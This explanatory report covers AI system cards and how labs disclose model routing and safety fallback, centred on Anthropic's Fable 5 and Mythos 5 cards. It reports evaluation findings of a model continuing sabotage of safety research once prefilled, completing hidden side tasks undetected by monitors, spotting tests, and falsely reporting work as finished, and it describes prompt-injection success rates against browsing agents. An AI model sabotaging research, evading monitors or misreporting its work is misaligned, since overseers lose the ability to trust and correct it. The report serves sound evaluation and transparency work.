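# System cards for frontier AI models: contents, length, and disclosure of routing and fallback

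## What a system card is and what routing and fallback mean

A system card is a report that an AI lab publishes with a new model. It covers what the model can do, which dangers the lab tested for, what the tests found and what safeguards the lab put in place. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the American companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), publish cards for their main releases. Outsiders rely heavily on these cards because labs do most of the testing themselves, before release.

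A person who types a question into a chatbot uses a served system, which consists of a model and the hidden instructions, filters and switching software around it. The switching software may pass the question to a different model from the one the person chose. Routing means choosing among several models for ordinary reasons such as speed or the difficulty of the question. Fallback means passing a request to another model, usually an older or weaker one, because a filter flagged the request or the user reached a usage limit. A lab can describe this setup in its system card, tell users when a switch happens, do both, or do neither.

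### From model cards to system cards

System cards grew out of a much shorter document, the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model should come with a record of one or two pages. Most of the nine researchers worked at Google, and they were mainly worried about bias. Faults in commercial systems had surfaced only after release. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition products failed to detect her face. The paper asked developers to publish results separately for groups defined by age, race or sex, and for combinations of those groups, because a good average can hide poor results for some of them. It cited the datasheets that accompany electronic components as a precedent.

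Mitchell and colleagues' template has nine headings: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. They filled it in for two programs, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. Each program has a single job, so a developer can name its intended users and list the uses outside its scope. The researchers did not ask companies to reveal proprietary training techniques.

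A model that writes code, answers medical questions and plans holidays fits this template badly. Its developer cannot list the uses in advance, and many of the dangers have little to do with error rates across groups. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard evaluation reports, notes that the original template has a place for ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments.

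Meta's products, such as Facebook and Instagram, combine many models, so a card for each model would not explain the whole product. In *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (2022), Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues proposed "system cards" that would describe a system's components, how they interact and how they use data. Meta's announcement, *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), gives the example of an image classifier. The same kind of classifier might help remove harmful posts in one product and choose which posts to show in another, with quite different effects on people. Meta's pilot card covered the ranking of the Instagram feed, and the company later published 22 cards for its ranking and recommendation systems.

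Meta also foresaw two problems that frontier labs now have. The first is that a card goes out of date as the system changes. Anthropic revised its June 9, 2026 card twice within sixteen days. The second is that a card with too much detail can help an attacker.

OpenAI brought the form to generative models. In *System Cards Go Hard*, Fakier suggests that the first system card may have been the one for DALL·E 2, an image generator from 2022, but notes that Meta's researchers had used the term earlier. The DALL·E 2 card was titled "Risks and Limitations" and, as quoted in a press report in the AI Incident Database, warned that even a harmless preview might motivate others to invest in similar technology. Much of the protection was outside the image model. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page describes filters on prompts and uploaded images, automated and human monitoring, and a release that began with a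 small group of trusted users.

OpenAI appended the *GPT-4 System Card* to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). In a footnote to the card, OpenAI credits both model cards and system cards as inspiration and says that the document "often takes the system level of analysis", meaning that it covers use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as well as the model itself. OpenAI listed twelve areas of risk, from false statements to weapons and cybersecurity, and engaged more than 50 experts to probe for them.

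Labs had a practical reason to widen the subject in this way. Once they relied on filters and access rules to make a release safe, a document about the trained model alone would have omitted much of their case for releasing it. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to an engine, which needs the rest of the car to go anywhere. Later OpenAI cards also describe safeguards outside the model. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* lists refusals by ChatGPT and classifiers on prompts in addition to changes in the model itself, and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a "core safety stack" carried over from the previous version.

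The names for these documents have never been standardized. Google publishes "model cards" and Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes", which Sidhpurwala and colleagues regard as close equivalents of system cards. In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls one Anthropic document a system card in the title and a "200+ page model card" in the text. A document's name therefore doesn't reliably show whether it describes a bare model or a product.

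### Cards, risk reports and safety frameworks

Two other kinds of document sit beside the card. A safety framework is a lab's standing policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. One threshold in it, CB-1, concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. A higher one, CB-2, concerns models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. (Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties in California and the European Union.)

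Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 distinguishes system cards from risk reports. A risk report assesses the overall risk from all of a lab's models and safeguards taken together, while a system card covers one new model and whether and how it changes the latest assessment. Anthropic publishes a system card with each major release but does not necessarily write a new risk report each time. Its policy does require an analysis of a new model's risks if the model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks the company has publicly analysed.

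The documents depend on one another, as those from summer 2026 show. In the June card, Anthropic rated alignment risk, the danger that models act against their developers' intentions and cause catastrophic harm, as "very low". The next risk report, published in August, covered the company's models and actions up to July 15. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, gives the rating as "low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations and refers to the August report for the discussion. The card's own section on alignment risk updates the claims and the core argument for the new model, but the comprehensive assessment is in the August report.

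### The path of a request

Suppose a user of a chat application asks for help finding a flaw in some network software. The application first combines the question with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the company has written for the model. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own chat site, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

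A safety classifier, a separate, usually smaller program, then checks whether the request belongs to a restricted area. Fable 5 launched with new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, for work that could accelerate frontier AI development, and for distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Such classifiers also flag harmless questions. Fortune (2026) quoted Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic acknowledged in the card that it had put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to release the model sooner.

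If the product has a router, this software then selects a model. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's models, GPT-5 combines a fast model, a deeper reasoning model and a router. The router chooses based on the type of conversation, its expected complexity, the need for tools and any intention the user has stated. The survey adds that the meaning of "model" becomes unclear when OpenAI uses one name for the whole system.

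The selected model writes the answer, a classifier may check it too, and the application displays the result. Products differ in the order of these steps, and some have no router. Users normally see only their question and the final answer. A poor reply may come from a weak model, a restrictive system prompt or a switch to another model, and users can seldom tell which from the text alone.

### Five events that users confuse

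Complaints that a chatbot "got worse" can refer to any of five different events.

| Event | What sets it off | What the user receives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing for speed or difficulty | The router's estimate of what the request needs | An answer from one of the product's regular models | GPT-5's router sends a simple question to the fast model |
| Fallback at a usage limit | The user has spent an allowance | An answer from a smaller or older model | On a plan with 50 messages a day, a smaller model answers the 51st |
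| Safety fallback | A classifier flags a restricted subject | An answer from another, usually weaker, model | Fable 5's application passes a flagged biology question to the older Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Outright block | A classifier flags a restricted subject | No answer | Fable 5's programming interface returns a refusal with a reason |
| Hidden degradation | Software detects a kind of request that the lab wants to hinder | A deliberately weakened answer, with no notice | Fable 5 at launch, on requests about building frontier models |

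How a flagged request is handled can depend on how a person reaches the model. A flagged request to Fable 5 triggers a fallback in the app but is blocked by default in the API that software developers use. A block differs from an ordinary refusal, in which the model writes a reply declining the request, as it learned to do in training.

Each of the first four events can happen with or without notice (a message on the screen or a field in the software response) at the time of use. Hidden degradation happens without notice by definition. An unannounced safety fallback has a similar effect on the user, who gets a weaker answer and does not know why. But outsiders can learn more about a fallback, because the answer comes from another released model, which they can test separately and which may have its own card. Nobody outside the lab can select and examine the weakened version that answers under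 hidden degradation.

The Fable 5 example also shows that disclosure in a document differs from notice to a user. Anthropic had mentioned the hidden safeguard in the June card, but the people whose requests triggered it saw no message. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, whereas an invisible one can be narrower and ready sooner. Within days Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and replaced the safeguard with a visible fallback.

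### Which configuration did the lab test?

If a lab tests one configuration and users get another, the system card may not describe the behaviour users see. This problem dates back to the GPT-4 card. OpenAI examined both an early version with minimal safety measures and the version it launched, but often described the early one when discussing risks. The launched version was much safer in most cases.

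Anthropic's June 2026 card covers more configurations. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. Anthropic chose which of the two to evaluate based on context and labeled the choice throughout. For expert testing of biological and chemical dangers, it used an earlier "helpful-only" version without the safeguards that make a model refuse. It did not directly compare that version with the final Mythos 5, but expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. In cybersecurity, Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 because Opus 4.8 handles the flagged tasks. Customers can therefore learn from Mythos 5's cybersecurity results what the weights can do, but very little about the answers they will get from a Fable 5 subscription.

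The bare model is the right one to test when estimating the worst case, because a thief who steals the weights gets no classifiers with them, and a user who gets around the classifiers reaches the model's full abilities. Someone deciding whether to buy the product, or checking whether its safeguards work, needs a safeguards-on test, which evaluates the served system with classifiers and fallback running. Labels do not always make clear which kind of test produced a result. In the September card, for example, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having "no safeguards" and in another as having "more permissive safeguards".

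No single kind of evidence settles the question. A card's text shows what a lab says it tested and which switches it acknowledges, though the product may behave differently. Page counts measure only length, and a very long card can still omit the router. Known cases in which users got no notice prove that this happens, but they can't be used to calculate how often. Tests of the served system come closest to the user's experience, but an outside tester who sees only answers may be unable to tell a switched model from a changed system prompt. Outside scores and reviews help compare labs, mostly on their documentation. For example, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, assesses the transparency and verifiability of the reporting, not the models. Promises and legal duties provide the standard for judging the rest, because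 without them a critic can show that a lab disclosed little but not that it broke a commitment.

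## What recent system cards contain

Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports tests in seven areas, and the September card for the next version covers the same seven. The configuration Anthropic tested varies by area.

| Part of the June card | Question it answers | Configuration tested |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks | Does the model reach a danger threshold in Anthropic's policy? | Mythos 5 and an earlier helpful-only version |
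| Cyber | Can the model attack software, and can people get past the filters? | Mythos 5 for ability; Fable 5 and a similarly protected Opus 4.8 for the filters |
| Harmful requests | Does the model decline harmful requests and still answer harmless ones? | Both |
| Agent safety | Does the model refuse harmful jobs when it has tools, and can hidden instructions hijack it? | Mostly Mythos 5 |
| Alignment | Does the model act against the intentions of its users or developers? | Mostly Mythos 5 |
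| Model welfare | How does the model describe its circumstances, and what does it prefer? | Mostly Mythos 5 |
| Capabilities | How well does the model do useful work? | One or both, depending on the test |

Anthropic ran most of these tests itself. The card also reproduces statements from outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Some of the least flattering results come from outside testers.

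### Biological and chemical weapons

The part on catastrophic risks begins with weapons, and some of its evidence comes from automated tests. On a set of virology questions with images, Mythos 5 scored 0.56, while human experts averaged 0.221. On two longer tasks about planning how to obtain a pathogen, it scored 0.77 and 0.91. Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 on these tasks notable. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners, scored 0.81 on the first of these tasks. Anthropic attributes Mythos 5's lower score to its shorter answers, which often skip small steps that the scoring rewards, rather than to a loss of ability.

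The strongest evidence came from an exercise in which six biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in language models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three pairs with general microbiologists did better than every pair with a plant disease specialist on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI tools.

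Anthropic took this as a sign that the model can make up for missing specialist knowledge. The result is striking, but the exercise was very small. Every team had the model, so nobody measured what either group would have produced without it. Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with five biologists, and this time the specialists did slightly better, although the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart. Anthropic considered the newer model modestly more capable, so the change in ranking probably had more to do with who took part than with the model.

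### From evidence to a decision

Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, the lower threshold, which concerns help with known weapons. Anthropic had been unable to rule out CB-1 for several weaker models, so it would have needed compelling evidence to place Mythos 5 below that threshold. It did not base the decision on any single score.

The harder decision was whether the model had reached CB-2, the threshold for replacing the rare experts who could develop new weapons. As evidence that it had, Anthropic lists the crop exercise, strong predictions about how modified virus shells assemble, and reports from experts that the model did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. But the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it carried out plans despite having detected flaws in them. In a separate trial, five teams used it to develop catastrophic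 scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory before launch, so it doesn't know whether they would work.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It placed the model near the threshold and thought it might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

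Anthropic then supplemented its CB-1 safeguards with the classifiers that pass advanced biology questions from Fable 5 to an older model. Vetted users can access Mythos 5's biological abilities through a separate programme. Anthropic acknowledged that a determined and well-resourced state could still have "a significant chance" of obtaining the unprotected abilities, for example by stealing the weights. It rated the overall risk from new weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model and with significant uncertainty.

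Neither threshold is defined by a score, so the company has a good deal of discretion. Outsiders can read the evidence and disagree with the conclusion, but they can't recalculate it.

Anthropic's higher threshold for influence campaigns concerns models that can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. In June, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5 completed 67.1% of the steps in a simulated campaign to suppress votes and 46.8% in one to inflame social divisions. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. In September, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range associated with the threshold. Anthropic called this result inconclusive because the test appeared to have become too easy and the targets were simulated rather than human.

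The targets were also simulated in June, when the lower scores helped to clear the model. This is defensible because failure in an easy simulation is decent evidence that a model would fail in reality, while success is much weaker evidence that it would succeed. But if the test can only be used to clear models, it stops being useful once they start passing it.

### Automated AI research

The part on catastrophic risks also covers whether the model could automate AI research. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerates AI progress. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of its own pace of progress.

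For the first route, the company relied mainly on its staff's experience with Mythos 5. It searched 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. In 41, the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. In one case, an employee asked the model to monitor a software release, and it reported that all was well while 77,000 errors accumulated, because it was searching for a different type of error.

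Examples like this are more informative than another benchmark score because they come from real work. But Anthropic gives no comparable count for its human engineers, and people also report unfinished work as finished.

Anthropic used to rely on a set of automated research tasks to rule out dangerous ability. Mythos 5 exceeds the top human threshold on all but one of them, so the company no longer bases its decision on the scores, though it still reports them.

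METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. It judged that the model probably could not "fully and reliably" automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. Anthropic correctly describes METR's judgment as consistent with its own conclusion, but METR's agreement is much more tentative than "consistent" suggests.

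### Cyber

In one of the cyber tests, Anthropic gave the model 50 categories of crash that an older Claude model had found in Firefox 147. The model had to work out which crashes were useful and turn one into a working attack. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%), compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview and 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The test used Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's process sandbox and some of its other defences, so a successful attack would not by itself compromise someone's computer.

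The UK AI Security Institute tested early versions of Mythos 5 on simulated company networks. The model completed an attack on one network in six of ten attempts. No model the institute has tested, including Mythos 5, has completed an attack on a similar network with some basic defences added, although Mythos 5 often reached step 21 of 23. The networks had no human defenders, and the institute told the model where to start and what to aim for.

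Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, which covers models that still need human input to carry out large operations. It added safeguards anyway, as it did for biology. A reader who looks only at which thresholds a model crossed will therefore miss much of what worried the company.

### Harmful requests

The next part covers more ordinary misuse and users in distress. Mythos 5 scored close to the maximum on Anthropic's tests of single exchanges, which covered 16 policy areas and seven languages. It gave a harmless response to 97.09% of harmful requests and refused only 0.03% of benign ones.

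Mythos 5 did less well in longer conversations. To test these, Anthropic's policy experts describe a fictional user, a Claude model plays that user, and a grader decides whether the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. Mythos 5 behaved appropriately in 54% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 70% for Mythos Preview. The margins of error are about 14 percentage points each, so the size of the decline is uncertain. Among other problems, Anthropic's reviewers noticed when reading the conversations that Mythos 5 more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, a kind of advice that clinicians dispute.

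Fable 5 scored 58% without a system prompt and 96% with the one Anthropic uses on its chat site. Anthropic rewrote that prompt before launch to address the problems its reviewers found. Other developers' apps don't get this protection unless the developers write similar instructions, which Anthropic encourages. The 96% therefore applies to Anthropic's site and is weak evidence about the many other products that run on the same model.

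### Agent safety

An agent is a model that can take actions, such as browsing the web or running programs. Agents are particularly vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

Anthropic tested browsing in 129 environments containing such attacks, with ten attempts in each. Without extra safeguards, 29.7% of the attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded, compared with 5.9% for Mythos Preview. The safeguards in use at the time cut the rate for Mythos 5 to 6.5%, which was still higher than for Mythos Preview (2.0%) and Opus 4.8 (0.5%). Anthropic then developed new safeguards that stopped every attack in the test.

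The 0% is good news, but Anthropic was still planning to deploy those safeguards when it published the card. The executive summary also leaves out the browser results. It describes Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to the two older models and highlights a record score on an outside benchmark, where attackers with 100 attempts had a 4.8% chance of success. Both statements are defensible, but someone choosing a browsing agent would also have wanted to know about the 6.5%.

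### Alignment

Most of the alignment part covers what the model does when nobody is trying to misuse it. The main test is an automated audit of about 2,900 sessions, in which one AI model sets up scenarios and tries to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the result. Claude models filled both roles, and Mythos 5 itself conducted half of the investigations. Mythos 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Mythos Preview.

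The UK AI Security Institute instead put the model in the role of a research agent inside an AI company and checked whether it would sabotage safety research. Mythos 5 never did so when it started from scratch. The institute then gave it transcripts in which it appeared to have already begun the sabotage, a technique called prefilling. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% each for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In the continued cases where the transcript included reasoning, Mythos 5's reasoning differed from its actions 69% of the time, compared with 68% for Mythos Preview.

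Anthropic does not consider the result actively dangerous, since testers wrote the first bad steps and a deployed model may never encounter such a transcript. The institute agrees that the implications for real use are uncertain but calls the increase noteworthy. It worries that a model might begin to misbehave for some other reason, such as misunderstanding what the user wants, and then fail to stop. The 14% figure covers only what happens after a first wrong step, so it doesn't measure how often Mythos 5 would take one.

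The institute and Anthropic also got different results on how hard the model is to monitor. In the institute's tests, Mythos 5 was better than Mythos Preview at completing a harmful side task without detection, but in Anthropic's two tests of the same kind it was worse. Anthropic thinks the most likely explanation is that the tasks and monitoring arrangements differed. The company deserves credit for publishing both results, since its own tests alone would have been more reassuring.

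Models can often tell when they are being tested, which is a problem for all of this evidence because a model that recognises a test might behave better in it. When the institute asked Mythos 5 which of two transcripts was real and which was an imitation, it was right 84% of the time, up from 72% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic tried suppressing the model's internal signs of suspicion and saw no dramatic change in behaviour. This is somewhat reassuring, but the institute was still unwilling to assume that good behaviour in its tests would carry over to real use.

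### Model welfare

Anthropic includes a welfare section because an AI model might have interests that matter morally, though the company doesn't claim to know whether it does. The tests measure what the model says about its situation, what it prefers and how stable its answers are. They do not address whether the model has experiences.

Another Claude model interviewed Mythos 5 about 41 topics, around 40 times on each. On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, Mythos 5 rated its feelings about its circumstances at 4.51 on average, the highest of the models compared. Mythos Preview averaged 4.43. In 99% of its responses, Mythos 5 also warned that it could not verify its own introspection.

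The self-report is hard to interpret because Anthropic trained the model that gave it, and the model's answers often included the caveat that its positive view might be a product of that training. The comparisons between models are probably more useful than the ratings themselves, since they could at least reveal a sudden change from one release to the next.

### Capabilities

The last main part covers useful work, from coding and mathematics to law and medicine. In SWE-bench Pro, for instance, a model must fix problems in actively maintained software projects. Averaged over five trials, Mythos 5 solved 80.3% of the problems and Fable 5 80%, against 69.2% for Opus 4.8.

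The list of tests changes quickly. Anthropic dropped SWE-bench Verified, an easier version on which Mythos 5 had scored 95.5%, from its September card. It also plans to retire a biology test because it doubts that the scores reflect whether a design would work. Replacing tests that are no longer useful makes sense, but it interrupts the series of scores that readers need to follow progress over several releases.

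Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the launch page for a later model, gives scores for the Fable models with safeguards on unless otherwise noted. The June table mixes scores with safeguards on and off, and for many tests it has only one of the two.

### Comparing cards from different labs

Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns release documents into trading cards, has 28 entries from nine labs. The newest entries from the larger American labs, excluding Anthropic, are OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, all from September 2026, and xAI's Grok 4.6, from August. The Chinese labs DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have one entry each, for V4-Pro and Kimi K3 respectively.

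Labs in both China and the United States commonly publish some document of this kind. The index shows little about how much these documents have in common. It lists Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 separately, although Anthropic covered both in a single card, and the labs listed did not necessarily test for the same dangers. OpenAI's GPT-4 card already included tests for dangerous uses and descriptions of safeguards in 2023, so at least those parts are not unique to Anthropic.

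Capability scores are the easiest part to compare. In Anthropic's June table, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 54.2%. But the table has no figure for GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified or for Gemini on HealthBench, a medical test. Anthropic took most of its competitors' numbers from their system cards or from public leaderboards. It warns that its results on one cyber benchmark may not be comparable with those of models tested with their normal safeguards on.

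Safety conclusions are much harder to compare. CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's own categories, so comparing "below CB-2" with another company's rating requires first comparing the definitions, the tests and the model versions tested.

Having outsiders run a shared test avoids some of these difficulties. Petri is an open-source audit of model behaviour, now maintained by the nonprofit Meridian Labs. Meridian and the UK AI Security Institute used it to put models from several developers through the same 173 scenarios, with judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Mythos 5 tied with other recent Claude models for the best results on nearly every measure. Petri relies on simulated users and tools, which makes it hard to create realistic scenarios, but for comparing labs this result is more useful than any company's description of its own model.

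### What is missing

Anthropic's account of how it trained Mythos 5 takes four paragraphs. The data were "a proprietary mix" of public internet material, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Anthropic says its web crawler identifies itself and avoids pages that need a password. The account doesn't give the names or sizes of the datasets, the size of the model, or the computing power used to train it. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, likewise lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. The September card adds a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, but its description of the data is almost identical.

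These omissions limit what outsiders can learn from the rest of the card. Without knowing the model's size or the computing power used to train it, they can't tell whether an improvement came from better methods or greater scale. They also can't check whether the model had already seen the test questions, because they don't have the training data. Keeping test material secret sometimes helps with the second problem. Two of Anthropic's biology tests use genetic sequences that its partner, Dyno Therapeutics, has never published, so the model is unlikely to have seen them in training.

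Anthropic also withholds some of the evidence behind its safety conclusions. It cites internal measures of how much AI speeds up its own research as a reason for thinking that Mythos 5 is below the threshold for automated research. It describes the result as "well short" of a sustained doubling but, citing competition, doesn't publish the full measures in the card. It has released some of them in a separate article, and METR received a small amount of additional evidence in private. Competitive secrecy may be a good reason to withhold the measures, but doing so is a real weakness because readers have to take the company's word on one of the most important questions in the document.

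Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic discloses a problem without giving its size. Because of technical errors, Anthropic accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's private reasoning during training. Such training could teach a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, where monitors look for them. Anthropic says only that the errors affected "a small fraction" of training episodes.

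As an unusual check on its own candour, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a draft of the alignment section and access to many internal Slack channels, and asked whether the draft was a fair account. The model replied that it was, but noted that competitive concerns had limited the detail in a few places and that the draft did not explain decisions that staff had expected to cause some of the regressions. Anthropic thought the review was slightly too favourable. A review by a company's own model cannot replace an independent audit, but readers can use the model's two criticisms to look for gaps.

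### Corrections and changes of judgement

Labs can revise a card after publishing it, and a changelog shows readers what changed. Anthropic's June card has a changelog on its second page. The June 11 entry deals mainly with a safeguard that the company had replaced. The June 25 entry lists three changes: a repaired link, a corrected description of how Anthropic had graded one benchmark, and a revision of the executive summary's alignment risk rating from "low" to "very low".

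The last item corrects a mistake in the summary and doesn't mean that Anthropic had become more confident about its model. The detailed section on alignment risk already gave the rating as "very low", and Anthropic changed the summary to match. For the sixteen days between the release and the correction, people who read only the summary got the wrong rating.

The return to "low" in September was a real change of judgement, as Anthropic explicitly rated the risk as low "rather than very low", citing the uncertainty left by the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. On the automated audit, the new model, Mythos 5.1, showed less misaligned behaviour than Mythos 5 but slightly more than Opus 5, another recent model. The rating depends on how far Anthropic trusts its evidence as well as on how a model behaves in tests, so it can get worse while the test results improve.

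Anthropic changed its mind once, but someone comparing only the summaries might think it did so twice, because they would see "low" on June 9, "very low" from June 25 and "low" again in September. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 also described the model's level of misaligned behaviour as "low", but that refers to how the model acted in the audit, not to the risk of a catastrophe.

Some corrections are missing from the changelog of the card that contains the error. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports a speedup of 16.53 times on an Anthropic test in which the model has to make a small language model train faster. In the June card for Fable 5, Anthropic explains that this was a misprint for 22.33. It had also found that the result depended on which processor the test ran on, and when it repeated the test on fixed hardware, Sonnet 4.6 reached 35.52. Charting progress from an old card therefore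 requires checking later cards for corrections.

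## How long system cards run and what the counts show

Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a little over 40 pages. Sixteen months later, the card for Fable 5 had more than 300. Most other labs publish much less in a single document, though some put material in separate papers or on web pages.

| Released | Model | Pages | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Just over 40 | One model |
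| By July 2025 | OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | 31.5 | Two models |
| By July 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 22 | A technical report |
| By July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | The card for a preview version |
| By July 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | 14.5 | A web page, printed from a browser |
| By July 2025 | Zhipu AI's GLM-4 | 12.5 | A technical report |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 120 to 122 | Two models |
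| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 147 | One model |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 | 26 | Rough count |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 244 | One model, without its separate risk assessment |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 317 to 319 | One model in two configurations |
| 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 77 | Rough count |
| 2026 | Meta's latest model | About 160 | Rough count |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 212 | One model in two configurations |

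The "By July 2025" figures come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks. It compared documents from seven labs and found no card for xAI's Grok 3. The figure of 244 comes from *Overview*, the front page of a wiki about the Mythos Preview card.

Page counts of the same document vary a little. Willison put the Claude 4 card at 120 pages, nearly three times the length of its predecessor, while the institute counted 122. For Fable 5, both Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* and Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a software company's documentation page, give 319 pages. The version that Anthropic corrected on June 25 ends on page 317. These small differences matter much less than what a lab leaves out of the document.

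### Reports in several pieces

Anthropic published a separate 25-page report on the model's safeguards along with the Claude 4 card. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro card had a 45-page companion paper on whether models can evade oversight and understand their own situation. By the Future of Life Institute's count, Anthropic's card was about seven times as long as Google's. With the companion documents included, the totals are 147 pages for Anthropic and 62 for Google, a ratio of about 2.4.

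Documents published as web pages are harder to measure in printed pages. The count of 14.5 pages for Llama 4 depends on how a browser prints the model's page on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI kept some of its test results on a Safety Evaluations Hub, which covered nine models in 2025 and isn't divided into pages.

Anthropic still publishes some of its risk reporting outside its system cards. On the day it released the 244-page card for Mythos Preview, it also published *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a separate assessment of the danger from misalignment in that model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has nearly 60 pages on the same kind of danger before its appendix on monitoring. Neither document is in the table, so the fall in card length from 317 pages in June to 212 in September doesn't measure how much Anthropic published over the summer.

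### Where the pages go

The tables of contents in the two Fable cards show how Anthropic divided the pages among the parts. For the counts below, each part runs from its first page through the page before the next part starts.

| Part | Fable 5, June | Fable 5.1, September |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks | 42 | 31 |
| Cyber | 12 | 14 |
| Harmful requests | 18 | 18 |
| Agent safety | 11 | 13 |
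| Alignment | 119 | 49 |
| Model welfare | 34 | 27 |
| Capabilities | 56 | 40 |
| Summary, contents, introduction and appendix | 25 | 20 |
| Total | 317 | 212 |

Alignment takes up 38% of the June card, more than twice the 18% given to capabilities. In the September card, alignment takes up 23% and capabilities 19%.

Alignment takes up about a quarter of the Claude 4 card (May 2025) and 44% of the Sonnet 4.5 card (September 2025). In the Mythos Preview card it runs from page 53 to page 143, or 37% of the total, according to *Section 4a* and *Section 4b* of the wiki. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic moves topics between sections. Honesty had its own section in the Sonnet 4.5 card, but in June 2026 its 11 pages were in the alignment section.

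The June card explains fallback on pages 13 and 14, in less than two full pages, or about half a percent of the document. Another three pages in the alignment part report tests of Fable 5 with its safeguards on, and four in the cyber part cover attempts to get past the filters. In September, Anthropic devoted two pages to the effect of fallback on behaviour.

A lab can explain in a few paragraphs when its software switches models and what the user sees, while an alignment test needs a description of the method, several charts and a discussion of what might have gone wrong. The small share of pages about switching is therefore not a fault in itself, but a customer who wants to know which model will answer has to find two pages among more than 300.

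### How long a card takes to read

An unofficial text-only copy of the June 11 version of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) has about 517,000 characters. At an average of 6.5 characters per word, including spaces and punctuation, that is roughly 80,000 words, the length of a typical novel.

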